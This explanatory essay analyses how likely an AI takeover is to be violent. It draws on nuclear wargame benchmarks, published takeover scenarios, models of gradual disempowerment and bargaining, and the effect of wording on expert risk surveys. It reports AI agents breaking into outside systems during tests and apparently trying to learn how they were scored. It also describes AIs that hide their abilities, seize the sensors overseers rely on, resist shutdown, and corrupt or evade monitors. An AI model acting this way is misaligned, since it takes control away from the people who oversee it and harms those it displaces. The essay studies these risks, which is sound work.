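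Payne also found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. If the same were true of conflicts between AIs and humans, an AI would find it harder to take over bloodlessly by making threats. But the players being threatened were language models that never made a concession, and real governments sometimes make them.

A much larger experiment found far less use of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how they worded the danger, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.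 Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

The gap between 2% and 86% is partly because the studies counted different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. That is still well below Payne's lowest figure of 64%, so the rest of the gap must have other causes. For example, an opponent who keeps escalating may draw a model into moves it would seldom recommend in answer to a single question.

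Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The choice of country mattered more. Nuclear answers averaged 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The researchers note that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate. They collected no human answers, so it is unknown whether the models were more aggressive than experts would have been. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

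In these experiments, the models played or advised the leaders of countries in fictional crises, and none had the chance to take power for itself. A model that writes a ruthless move for a fictional president may be imitating descriptions of such leaders in its training data. The results are better evidence about the risk of using AI for military advice than about how a misaligned AI would pursue its own goals. Jensen and colleagues also warn that their findings hold only for the model versions they tested.

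### Intrusions and irrational behaviour

Events in 2026 provided some evidence from outside simulations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

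These intrusions show that AI agents may go well beyond what people have authorised in order to reach a goal. They are much weaker evidence about violence, because an agent's willingness to break into a computer system to do better on a test doesn't show whether it would be willing to kill people for power.

Levin argues that the behavior of today's models is another reason to expect violence. Most arguments about strength and patience assume that an AI will weigh its options and kill only if it gains from it. Levin says that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. He thinks a future AI might do something similar. In his example, the result of a physics experiment upsets an AI's picture of the world so badly that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself.

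The evidence for this is mixed. METR's account of the Hugging Face agents describes behavior closer to single-minded pursuit of a goal than to a breakdown. But the models that Jensen and colleagues tested were often inconsistent. In 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some of its five attempts and a non-nuclear one on others, though only the order of the options changed. The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. If future AIs are this erratic, a very strong one might kill people without needing to, and its strength would make the result worse.

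## Can humans lose control without a fight?

An AI doesn't have to overpower people who hand it control. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios that researchers had described, and some of them involve no war. It defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Like Christiano's definition, this one includes cases where people gave power away.

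### Seven stories of takeover

In some of the stories, AI becomes vastly more capable within months or less, while in others it improves over years. The stories also differ in whether one AI or many end up in control.

| Story | How AI systems gain control | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One AI suddenly outstrips everyone and defeats all opposition | Not specified; it could use persuasion, hacking or weapons |
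| Flash economy | Within months, several AIs run whole industries and people depend on them | No war, but people later die as farmland, water and oxygen run out |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | People slowly delegate decisions to AIs that pursue easily measured goals | No violent takeover |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | AIs that want the world to look good seize the sensors people use to check on it | Violent at the end |
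| Production web | Companies' AIs maximise output and nobody manages to regulate them | Industry kills everyone as a side effect |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | AIs behave well while they are weak, then strike during a crisis | Probably more violent than the other slow stories |
| Soft takeoff | One AI among many pulls ahead until it can defeat humans and rival AIs | Not specified |

In the slow stories, how much violence Clarke and Martin expect depends on the AIs' goals. In part 1 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, developers train AIs to improve measurable things, such as the number of reported crimes or how satisfied people say they are. The measurements cover so much of life that the AIs would find it hard to kill everyone without making the figures worse. The AIs also have no need to attack, because people keep giving them more to run. Even so, Clarke and Martin give only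 about a 50% chance that these AIs leave some humans alone.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also by Christiano, the measurements are easier to fake. The AIs eventually find it easier to control the sensors than to make the world good, and they kill or disempower anyone who might take the sensors back. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, training has produced AIs with some unrelated goal, such as avoiding shutdown. They turn on people during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when winning takes less capability. Clarke and Martin expect more violence in this scenario because these AIs don't care whether the world looks good to anyone, though they note that a fight over sensors might look much the same.

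A less violent takeover doesn't necessarily kill fewer people. In *Production web*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, no AI has to attack anyone, but everyone dies once industry has used up the drinking water and the oxygen.

Three of these stories were also options in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers. On average, respondents estimated that brain in a box would account for 16% of existential catastrophes from AI, part 2 of *What failure looks like* for 16%, and part 1 for 18%. If every takeover of the first two kinds were violent and every one of the third kind bloodless, violent takeovers would make up 32 of these 50 percentage points, or 64%. That share would be lower if some hostile takeovers were bloodless, and higher if some slow handovers later turned violent.

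Stories of a slow takeover also need a reason why people keep using AIs that misbehave. Clarke and Martin say this is partly because the AIs are profitable and partly because repairs work for a while. There would be no disaster if every fault were easy to fix, and repeated accidents would probably frighten people into stopping if no fault could be fixed. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when each repair works and people trust the systems with more, until the systems are too capable to correct. How plausible this seems depends on the precedent one chooses. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even when they might have helped it win, but people kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change.

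### Barnett's handover

In 2023, Barnett described the route to disaster from AI that he found most likely:

1. AI systems improve gradually in almost every respect.
2. People use them to automate work. Within one to ten years, the share of economic output that AIs and robots produce goes from 10% to nearly 100%, and growth becomes at least ten times faster.
3. People retire because their labour is no longer worth much. They keep their titles but leave the real decisions to AIs.
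4. AIs control essentially everything. Almost all of them are content to work for humans at first, although their values differ slightly from ours.
5. The AIs' values drift, for instance through cultural evolution, until the AIs decide to stop listening to humans.
6. Humans lose power or go extinct, perhaps only years after the first AGI.

The AIs in this scenario start out almost perfectly aligned and don't deceive anyone. Barnett called the scenario "somewhat likely" and very bad. He gave it no more than a 50% chance, mainly because people could use honest AIs to predict the outcome and ask them how to prevent it.

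In 2025, Barnett said this was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he had been unclear about what he meant by disempowerment. He objects mainly to AIs taking power by force, and much less to humans willingly handing it over. A critic thought he had gone from fearing the scenario to promoting it. Barnett answered that his views had changed, but less than the critic inferred.

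The fifth step of his story fits neither of his two categories. Humans have agreed to let AIs run things on their behalf, but not to let the AIs ignore them. The AIs don't need force either, since they already run everything. By Greenblatt's definition this is a takeover, because the AIs break their side of the deal, and it is bloodless if nobody dies. Barnett's moral defence of a voluntary transfer applies here only if people knew from the start that they might never get their power back.

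The drift in values could happen even if most AIs remained well disposed to humans for some time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AIs that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. In an invented example, aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned AIs then multiply faster unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30% of what they have, the expected loss is 15% and they die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, the expected loss falls to 7.5% and they displace the aligned ones.

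When the monitors are AIs from the population they watch, they can become corrupted too. In this example, a monitoring system that initially catches half of the misaligned AIs fails once more than a third of all AIs are misaligned. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside that population.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In Barnett's scenario, AIs eventually decide to disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any such decision. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also less visibly, because economies, states and cultures have always needed human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't ignore all of them for long, even if it cares little about their welfare. If AI does the work instead, the government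 loses that reason to listen to them.

People can lose control in several parts of society at once. In the economy, they lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material increasingly shapes what they believe. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy may leave little room for democratic participation. These losses can reinforce each other, since people with no economic role have less money and influence to defend their political role.

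This could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. A company might replace its staff with AI to keep up with a competitor, or a ministry might do it to save money, without anyone intending to remove humans from power. The theory is less convincing about how far the process would go. Institutions that no longer need people have one less reason to serve them, but laws, habits and the sympathies of those in charge may still hold institutions back. Kulveit and colleagues think these restraints depend partly on human influence, so they could weaken as people lose it.

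### What people would lose

Bales accepts that AIs could gain some kinds of power without anyone losing power. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. But nobody can gain illegitimate power over other people without those people losing something. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about the ability to achieve things, so it doesn't immediately show that humans would lose anything. Whether they would depends on how AIs get this ability and what they do with it.

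Bales thinks AIs would have most reason to control people while their own abilities were in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't control anyone, and a much stronger one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. Even in the middle range, an AI might do better to hire people than to coerce them, because coerced people would fight back, with the help of any AIs they still controlled. He also doubts that the zone must exist, since an AI capable of controlling humanity might already be too capable to need to.

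However, an AI that has no reason to control people may still take the resources they need to live. Bales expects this mainly from AIs whose goals have no limit in time or scale. An AI that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more land and energy. Taking them could leave people without food or shelter.

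People could also live well and still lose their say over the future. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave the Earth to humans because they care about them a little, or because humans have weapons so destructive that the Earth isn't worth attacking. Humans then have no influence over most of what civilisation does. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because that partly depends on how bad one thinks it is.

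*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a loss permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AIs run its ministries but could dismiss them next year hasn't permanently lost control. If it could not dismiss them, its elected leaders might still hold office and sign laws without affecting what happens. The two situations would be hard to tell apart until the country tried to take its power back.

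### When a peaceful deal leaves people worse off

The bargaining model of war compares a deal with fighting, whereas Mohseni compares a deal with life before AI. In a negotiation, each side can count on getting only what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose people's welfare was 100 before AI and would fall to 60 if they failed to reach a deal with the AIs. They would do better to accept a deal worth 70, and the AIs might accept it too. There would then be no war, but people would be 30% worse off than if they had never built AI.

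The talks can fail without anyone going to war. AIs might simply outbid people for land, energy and materials. Mohseni finds that an AI with no concern for humans will leave them as well off as before only if

share humans need < AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose

The share humans need is the fraction of all resources that would restore their old standard of living. The AI's dependence is the fraction of its output it would lose without human cooperation. The last term is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce using every resource available to it.

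For example, suppose AI technology makes resources in human hands five times as productive. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need 20% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, a deal that meets their needs is possible. Later, robots take over more of the work and the AI's dependence on people falls to 10%, while people could still do damage worth 5%. Together these come to 15%, less than the 20% people need, so the AI will reject every deal that meets their needs. If productivity then doubled, people would need only 10%, and such a deal would be possible again.

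Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee people a good deal. An AI that is much better at bargaining may pay them just enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before AI, even if it can produce nothing without them. Once the AI neither needs nor fears people, the right-hand side is zero, so greater productivity can't help. An AI that doesn't care about people then loses by leaving them any land.

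Mohseni assumes that AIs will become less dependent on people and doesn't claim to have proved it. The dependence might not end if new jobs that only humans can do keep appearing. He also assumes that people's ability to do damage will grow more slowly than AI output. Destroying ten data centres would seriously weaken an AI that has twenty but barely affect one that has a million.

The model also assumes that the AI wants what people have. Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without using their resources. This would end cooperation, but people would be no worse off than before. He thinks an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources, but one with limited goals might not. Bales reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument.

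With both kinds of leverage gone, people keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. How much it must care depends again on whether its demand for resources has a limit. If that demand grows without limit relative to human needs, Mohseni finds that the AI must be almost perfectly aligned. That is a much stricter condition than the slight care that Greenblatt thinks would probably save people's lives. The conditions differ partly because Mohseni asks what would preserve living standards, and survival requires less. Mohseni also assumes an AI that weighs each unit of resources it could give humans against its own uses for that unit, while Greenblatt assumes one that would set aside a tiny share for them however rich it became.

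At least one population has shrunk without a war once nobody needed its work. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But horses couldn't own farms, vote or foresee their replacement, so the comparison is most relevant to a future in which people have already lost such protections.

### Who would pay for people's keep?

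One reader asked Barnett about a similar case, in which AIs break no laws but their purchases, over months or years, leave many people unable to provide for themselves. The AIs might, for instance, buy farmland and use it for something else. Another reader imagined AIs that outcompete humans "fair and square" until they own everything, including all rights to water, partly because nobody cared enough to guarantee people a minimum.

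Barnett said it would be bad if a large fraction of humans became destitute and died, whether AIs or other humans caused it. But he thought this was unlikely if AIs had legal rights, because automation would produce so much wealth that supporting every human would be easy. People could live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity or help from relatives. Some could also work in jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

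The first reader objected that there would be far too few such jobs for the number of people who depend on work, and doubted that wealth produced by machines would automatically become goods for humans. If more than 90% of people relied on welfare or charity, they would also lose the bargaining power that protects them now.

Mohseni's model helps show that Barnett's reply is only a partial answer. Abundance makes people cheap to support, which reduces the share they need, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to support them. Welfare payments require a government that wants to make them, and dividends require courts that still enforce human property rights. If AIs run the government and the courts, both sources of income depend on the AIs respecting the arrangement. Mohseni thinks laws enforced by AIs would protect people only if those AIs cared about them or had some built-in constraint.

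Barnett could answer that courts protect many people today who couldn't protect themselves. AIs might also want secure property rights for dealing with each other, and might not want to set a precedent by robbing humans. These protections would cover savings better than welfare, since an AI could respect property rights and still vote to end payments to people who own nothing. Someone with no land or shares would then depend on charity, even if the transfer of power had been peaceful and lawful.

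The harm would probably fall unequally. Mohseni shows that people keep their leverage only if they control something the AIs can't get elsewhere. If several groups can supply it, the AIs can play them off against each other until each group gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controls the supply of computer chips might therefore stay rich long after everyone else has lost their influence. Whether the others live well would then depend on how generous that group is.

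### Could a slow transfer turn violent later?

People who lose their livelihoods may resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe many ways in which one loss leads to another, but none in which society notices and organises resistance. Jedlička considers a smooth transition to a society ruled by technology unlikely, "at least not without attempts at significant revolt".

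Jedlička's main evidence is historical. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also sees early signs of resistance to AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the 2023 contract fight by Hollywood's writers. The workers AI replaces are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their income to it.

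These examples are better evidence that people would revolt than that they would win or that many would die. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also thinks governments could prevent much of the conflict by sharing the gains, and that the European Union may be better placed to do this than the United States. He gives reasons to expect attempts at revolt but doesn't estimate the probability of one.

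Jedlička writes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces strengthened by AI would hold off a revolution, and that AI would neutralise or placate most people. Their argument about labour suggests why this might work. Rulers who needed human soldiers had to worry that the soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that worry. A revolt would then be less likely to succeed, but might not be less bloody. People might never begin a revolt that looked hopeless, or the state might kill a great many of them because nobody in its forces objected.

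Countries could also lose the ability to resist before any fighting starts. In *Flash economy*, also by Critch, most people are delighted in the first year, with free housing and perhaps a guaranteed income. By the second year, any state that tries to slow down quickly falls behind economically, and the AIs' factories are too well defended to attack. People later run out of water and have no realistic way to fight for it.

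Resistance would be most likely to succeed early, while AIs still need people. But people may miss this chance because, as Mohseni points out, even a well-meaning AI can have a reason to hide its abilities if it expects people to stop it. If people wait to resist until they are hungry, they may have to attack AIs that already run the power stations and the police.

Humans could also hand over power slowly and peacefully and then die because of how AIs use it, even if the AIs never revolt. Clarke and Martin describe a variant in which countries give AIs command of their drones and weapons factories. The AIs serve their own governments faithfully but misjudge each other's strength and commit in advance to wars that nobody can call off. In another variant, companies' AIs keep trying to defraud one another until they fight physically and kill bystanders.

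Even if Jedlička is right about resistance and revolt is likely, most completed takeovers could still happen without mass killing. As an invented example, suppose that people revolt against 60 of 100 gradual transfers of control to AIs. They stop 20, and 20 of the 40 failed revolts end in mass killing. AIs then gain control in 80 cases, of which 20, or 25%, are violent. If 35 of the 40 failed revolts ended in mass killing, the share would be about 44%.

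## How does the wording of the question change the answer?

The AI Impacts surveys ask AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% may be thinking of a massacre, of a peaceful transfer of power that nobody can undo, or of some mixture. Separate answers for extinction and disempowerment wouldn't show how likely a violent takeover is either, since a bloodless takeover can still end in extinction.

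Other surveys combine events too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash might count.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll that asked 1,770 American adults two separate questions. Sixty-three per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control AI, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so dividing 53 by 63 does not show that a loss of control would be 84% likely to end in destruction. Someone who called both events "somewhat likely" might put one at 90% and the other at 55%.

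### Three versions of one question

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. They wrote three versions of the extinction question and chose at random which one a respondent saw.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Time limit | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
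| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the event in the second version can't be more likely than the event in the first. Yet its median is twice as high. Anyone who gave 5% to the first version and 10% to the second would be contradicting themselves, but no respondent saw both, so the table doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

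Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the groups should have held similar views on average, and the gap must come from the wording or from chance. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people in each group, also had medians of 5% and 10%. So naming a cause probably raises the answers, even though the question then describes a narrower event.

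The medians make the effect of the wording look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. Only the version about control had more than half of respondents at or above 10%, so its median was 10% instead of 5%.

The time limit lowered the mean slightly, as it should. A reader in the forum discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than 100 years away.

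AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the median for the first version rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The other two versions combined must therefore have averaged about 18%, but these figures don't show whether naming the loss of control still raised the answers.

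Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. The replies also differed far more than any change of wording would explain. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which the median answer was 10%, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

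### Other changes of wording

In 2023, respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave the worst category, which had human extinction as its example, a mean of 9%. That is well below the 14–19% for extinction or disempowerment, even though respondents had to assume for this question that human-level AI would exist.

A reader in the same forum discussion suggested that the answers would be consistent if some researchers thought severe disempowerment was good. If so, part of the 14–19% covers a loss of power that these researchers don't mind, which would presumably be nonviolent. But the format could also explain the gap. A respondent who must divide 100% among all futures has to lower the good outcomes to raise the worst one, whereas someone asked only about extinction doesn't have to think about the good outcomes.

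In these surveys, wording affects the dates most. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. The gap has persisted, and in the latest survey the dates are 2042 and 2098.

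Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The people asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. The two groups may also have understood the question differently, for instance by assuming that only occupations require physical work.

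Even the answers to a direct question about catastrophe may reveal little about what worries people most. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% when asked and still worry more about fake videos.

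### When detail makes an event seem likelier

Naming a cause makes an event more specific, and a more specific event can never be more probable than the general one that includes it. People often judge otherwise. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. A *conjunction* is an event in which two things both happen, and

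P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens.

In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the second answer sound more like Linda.

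Forecasters made a similar mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% in the first group and more than three times as high, 0.47%, in the second, where the invasion gave a reason for the suspension. These averages are geometric means, which reduce the weight of very high answers.

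Suppose researchers asked one group for the probability that AI takes over, and another for the probability that AI takes over by releasing a pathogen. The first group might struggle to imagine how software could seize power, while the second group's question would describe one way, so they might give a higher number. Dividing the second answer by the first to estimate the share of takeovers that involve a pathogen could then give more than 100%. The same calculation with the analysts' figures implies that 336% of diplomatic breaks would follow an invasion of Poland.

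We can't tell from this which group was closer to the truth. The analysts who read about Poland may have estimated too high because the story was persuasive, or the others may have overlooked a real danger. Similarly, someone who had never thought about engineered viruses may be right to raise their estimate of a takeover after hearing about them. But they should then raise it for takeovers in general, and keep their estimate for a takeover using a pathogen below that.

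Asking people to count cases instead of estimating percentages can make them less likely to rate a subset as larger than the group that contains it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Imagining 100 futures and counting the takeovers, then the violent ones among them, may prevent the same mistake, because it makes it easier to see that violent takeovers can't outnumber all takeovers.

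### When listing possibilities raises the total

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explained a related effect. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

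s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when the ways it could happen are listed, because they overlook some of those ways or take them less seriously when they read only a general description.

In one experiment, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a person who had died in the United States had died of natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes was 32%, but the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. More than nine in ten American deaths were natural, so listing the causes made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate but the estimate for unnatural deaths less accurate.

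For a takeover, it matters a lot which side the questioner lists. Suppose someone finds a violent takeover and a bloodless one equally well supported, and gives each a support of 1. Their chance of violence given takeover is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A questionnaire now reminds them that an AI could release a virus, use armed drones or start a nuclear war, and these three have supports of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Violence now has a total support of 1.7, and its judged probability rises to 1.7 / 2.7, or 63%. If the questionnaire had instead listed blackmail, fraud and control of the power grid, with the same supports, the probability of violence would have fallen to 1 / 2.7, or 37%. (All these supports are invented.)

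So the same person could answer 37%, 50% or 63% without learning anything new. Deaths are easier to picture than a slow loss of influence, so violent scenarios may come to mind more readily even when nobody lists them. But someone who has read a lot about gradual disempowerment may have the opposite bias, with many nonviolent scenarios in mind and only a vague idea of a war.

Support theory may also explain the AI Impacts result. The question about "future AI advances" doesn't mention any of the many ways they could cause a catastrophe, while the question about "human inability to control" AI mentions one of the most familiar.

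### When listing steps lowers the total

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by dividing one path into many steps. In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

or about 2%, and Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this example to criticise what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks people tend to give every stage a cautious, middling probability and forget that each figure should assume success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has already survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump's chances had been 50%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been 18%. People also tend to overlook other routes to the same result that skip some of the stages.

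The objection matters for AI because several well-known estimates are products. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six claims: advanced AI is feasible by 2070, people have strong incentives to build it, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways, they go on to disempower humanity, and this is a catastrophe. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

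A defender of such estimates can reply that multiplying is correct if each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, and that a critic who thinks a factor is too low should say which one and why. The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy is also too easy to make, since it could be used to dismiss any small number reached in steps. Some plans do fail because too many things have to go right. Splitting an estimate into steps also at least shows where people disagree.

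One check is to multiply the chances of each step for the opposite outcome too. If humans also have to succeed at five things to stay in control, and each has an 80% chance, the product is 33%. Someone who gets 5% for a takeover and 33% for humans staying in control has left 62% unaccounted for, and has probably set some factors too low or forgotten some routes to either outcome.

Both mistakes are possible in the argument about pathogens. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, said he could easily imagine an AI tricking a human into building and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that the AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that the sequence, temperature, order and environment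 all have to be right, and that if one piece is out of place "the whole thing collapses".

The virus is easy to imagine from the story but looks unlikely from Xing's list. If the plan needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. If the AI had two independent ways of completing each step, each with a 50% chance, a step would succeed 75% of the time and the whole plan 24% of the time. The AI could also try again after a failure, unless the failure alerted people. Xing's objection still counts against this weapon, but it counts less against violent takeover in general, which could use other weapons.

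Estimating the share of takeovers that would be violent requires breaking the bloodless route into steps too. A bloodless takeover also involves many steps, including deceiving governments, gaining control of power grids and keeping every rival AI in check. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of each step in the violent route but judges the bloodless route as a whole will probably get a violent share that is too low.

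### Percentages, odds and ranges

The answer format can matter even more than the event being asked about. In a 2023 experiment for the Forecasting Research Institute, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI in different formats. One format was a percentage. Another was odds, such as one in a thousand, given after people saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. If the typical answer in one format were 5%, a factor of a million would make it one in 20 million in the other.

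Few people have a precise number in mind for such a question, so they probably take a hint from the scale and any examples they are shown. Percentages suggest whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The odds of rare accidents, given as examples, make one in a million seem like a normal answer. The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

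Grace and colleagues think something similar could affect AI researchers, though perhaps less, because they are used to numbers. Researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities, which suggests that more examples wouldn't reduce their answers dramatically.

The probability that a takeover would be violent, given that one happens, might vary less with the question's format than the probability of a takeover does. If a change of format divided both the probability of a takeover and the probability of a violent takeover by a million, their ratio would stay the same. But this works only if both answers come from the same format, because dividing one person's odds by another's percentage could give almost any result.

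### Hidden conditions and a public talk

People who give a personal estimate often add a deadline or condition, which gets lost when others repeat the number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several recent estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

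Williams may not be the most pessimistic of the three. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was 80% likely and would reduce the risk to 5%, his overall estimate would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. A reader of Hanania's newsletter argued that some optimists, conversely, may give low figures because they expect governments to restrict AI.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the AI Impacts question with the added condition that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The audience answered it before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares gave a short talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments.

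Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. But 54 of them chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one, and the mean rose only from about 50% to 57%. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up.

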